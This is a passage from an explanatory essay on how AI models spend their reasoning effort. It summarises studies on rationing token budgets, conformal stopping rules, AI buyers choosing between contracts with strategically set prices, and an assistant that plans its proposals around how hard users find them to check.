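A model with one token budget for several questions, like the quiz contestant with one bit for two games, should use its tokens where they earn the most points. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave reasoning models a shared token budget for a list of questions worth different numbers of points. The models failed to ration their reasoning across the questions, although the instructions in some versions of the test suggested skipping questions that would take too many tokens for the points they offered.

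A stopping rule can do some of this rationing. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set an acceptable error rate, then stops the reasoning when the model is confident enough or when the problem looks unsolvable. Stopping once the model is confident carries a small risk of a wrong answer, and stopping on problems that look unsolvable avoids using thousands of tokens where the model won't succeed anyway. The method met the user's error target with less computation. However, it limits how often the model is wrong, not how much is lost with each error, and a rule that makes more mistakes can still earn more, as in the website tests.

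In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026), a small language model chose between two subscription contracts with complicated fees. It made the best choice 30% of the time with 256 reasoning tokens, 50% with 1,024 and 87% with 8,192. The contracts' prices didn't respond to the buyer. But in a real market, a seller who knows that a buyer will accept anything within €5 of the best offer has a reason to charge more.

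To study such incentives, Ning calculated the most profitable prices for sellers facing different AI buyers. A buyer with a calculator made the best choice 84% of the time, while one that received the correct total prices did so 69% of the time. But when sellers set their prices strategically, the less accurate buyer gained more, 53 units compared with 33. This ranking is uncertain, because the difference ranged from −13 to 34 units when Ning repeated the calculation on resampled contracts. The sellers were also simulated. Still, the example shows why a tolerance that is safe with fixed options may not be safe when someone else sets the options.

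### Assistants for people with limited attention

A programmer may reject an excellent rewrite of their code because it would take too long to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, designed an assistant that takes this into account. It predicts that the user will accept a proposal with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\Delta V-\rho d^2)}},$$

where ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things for the user, d is the size of the change and ρ is how hard the user finds it to evaluate changes. This is the soft rule for two options, with a default that leans more toward rejection as the change gets larger.

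With β at 1 and ρ at 0.3, the user would accept a size-4 rewrite worth 3 units only 14% of the time, but a size-1 fix worth 1 unit 67% of the time. Offering the small fix therefore gains more on average. An assistant can also learn from a refusal, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it learns most about ρ from proposals the user will probably reject.

They tested the assistant on simulated users who each wanted to reach the end of one of four branches. The assistant didn't know which branch and had five proposals to get the user there. When large changes were hard to evaluate, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 22% for an assistant that also learned about the user but planned only one step ahead, and 99% for one that knew the user's preferences and limits from the start. When large changes were easier to evaluate, the new assistant had no advantage.

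In a second task, the assistant could make only two proposals. It used the first to find out what the user wanted, even though another proposal would have been worth more immediately. It succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 56% for an assistant that looked equally far ahead but didn't consider what it would learn from the first answer.

The simulated users followed the same formula that the assistant used to predict them, so the results show only that planning around a user's limits can help if the assistant models those limits correctly. They are not evidence that real users follow the formula. If people respond to higher stakes as weakly as they did in the experiments with colored balls, an assistant that assumes a constant β will misjudge which proposals they will check.
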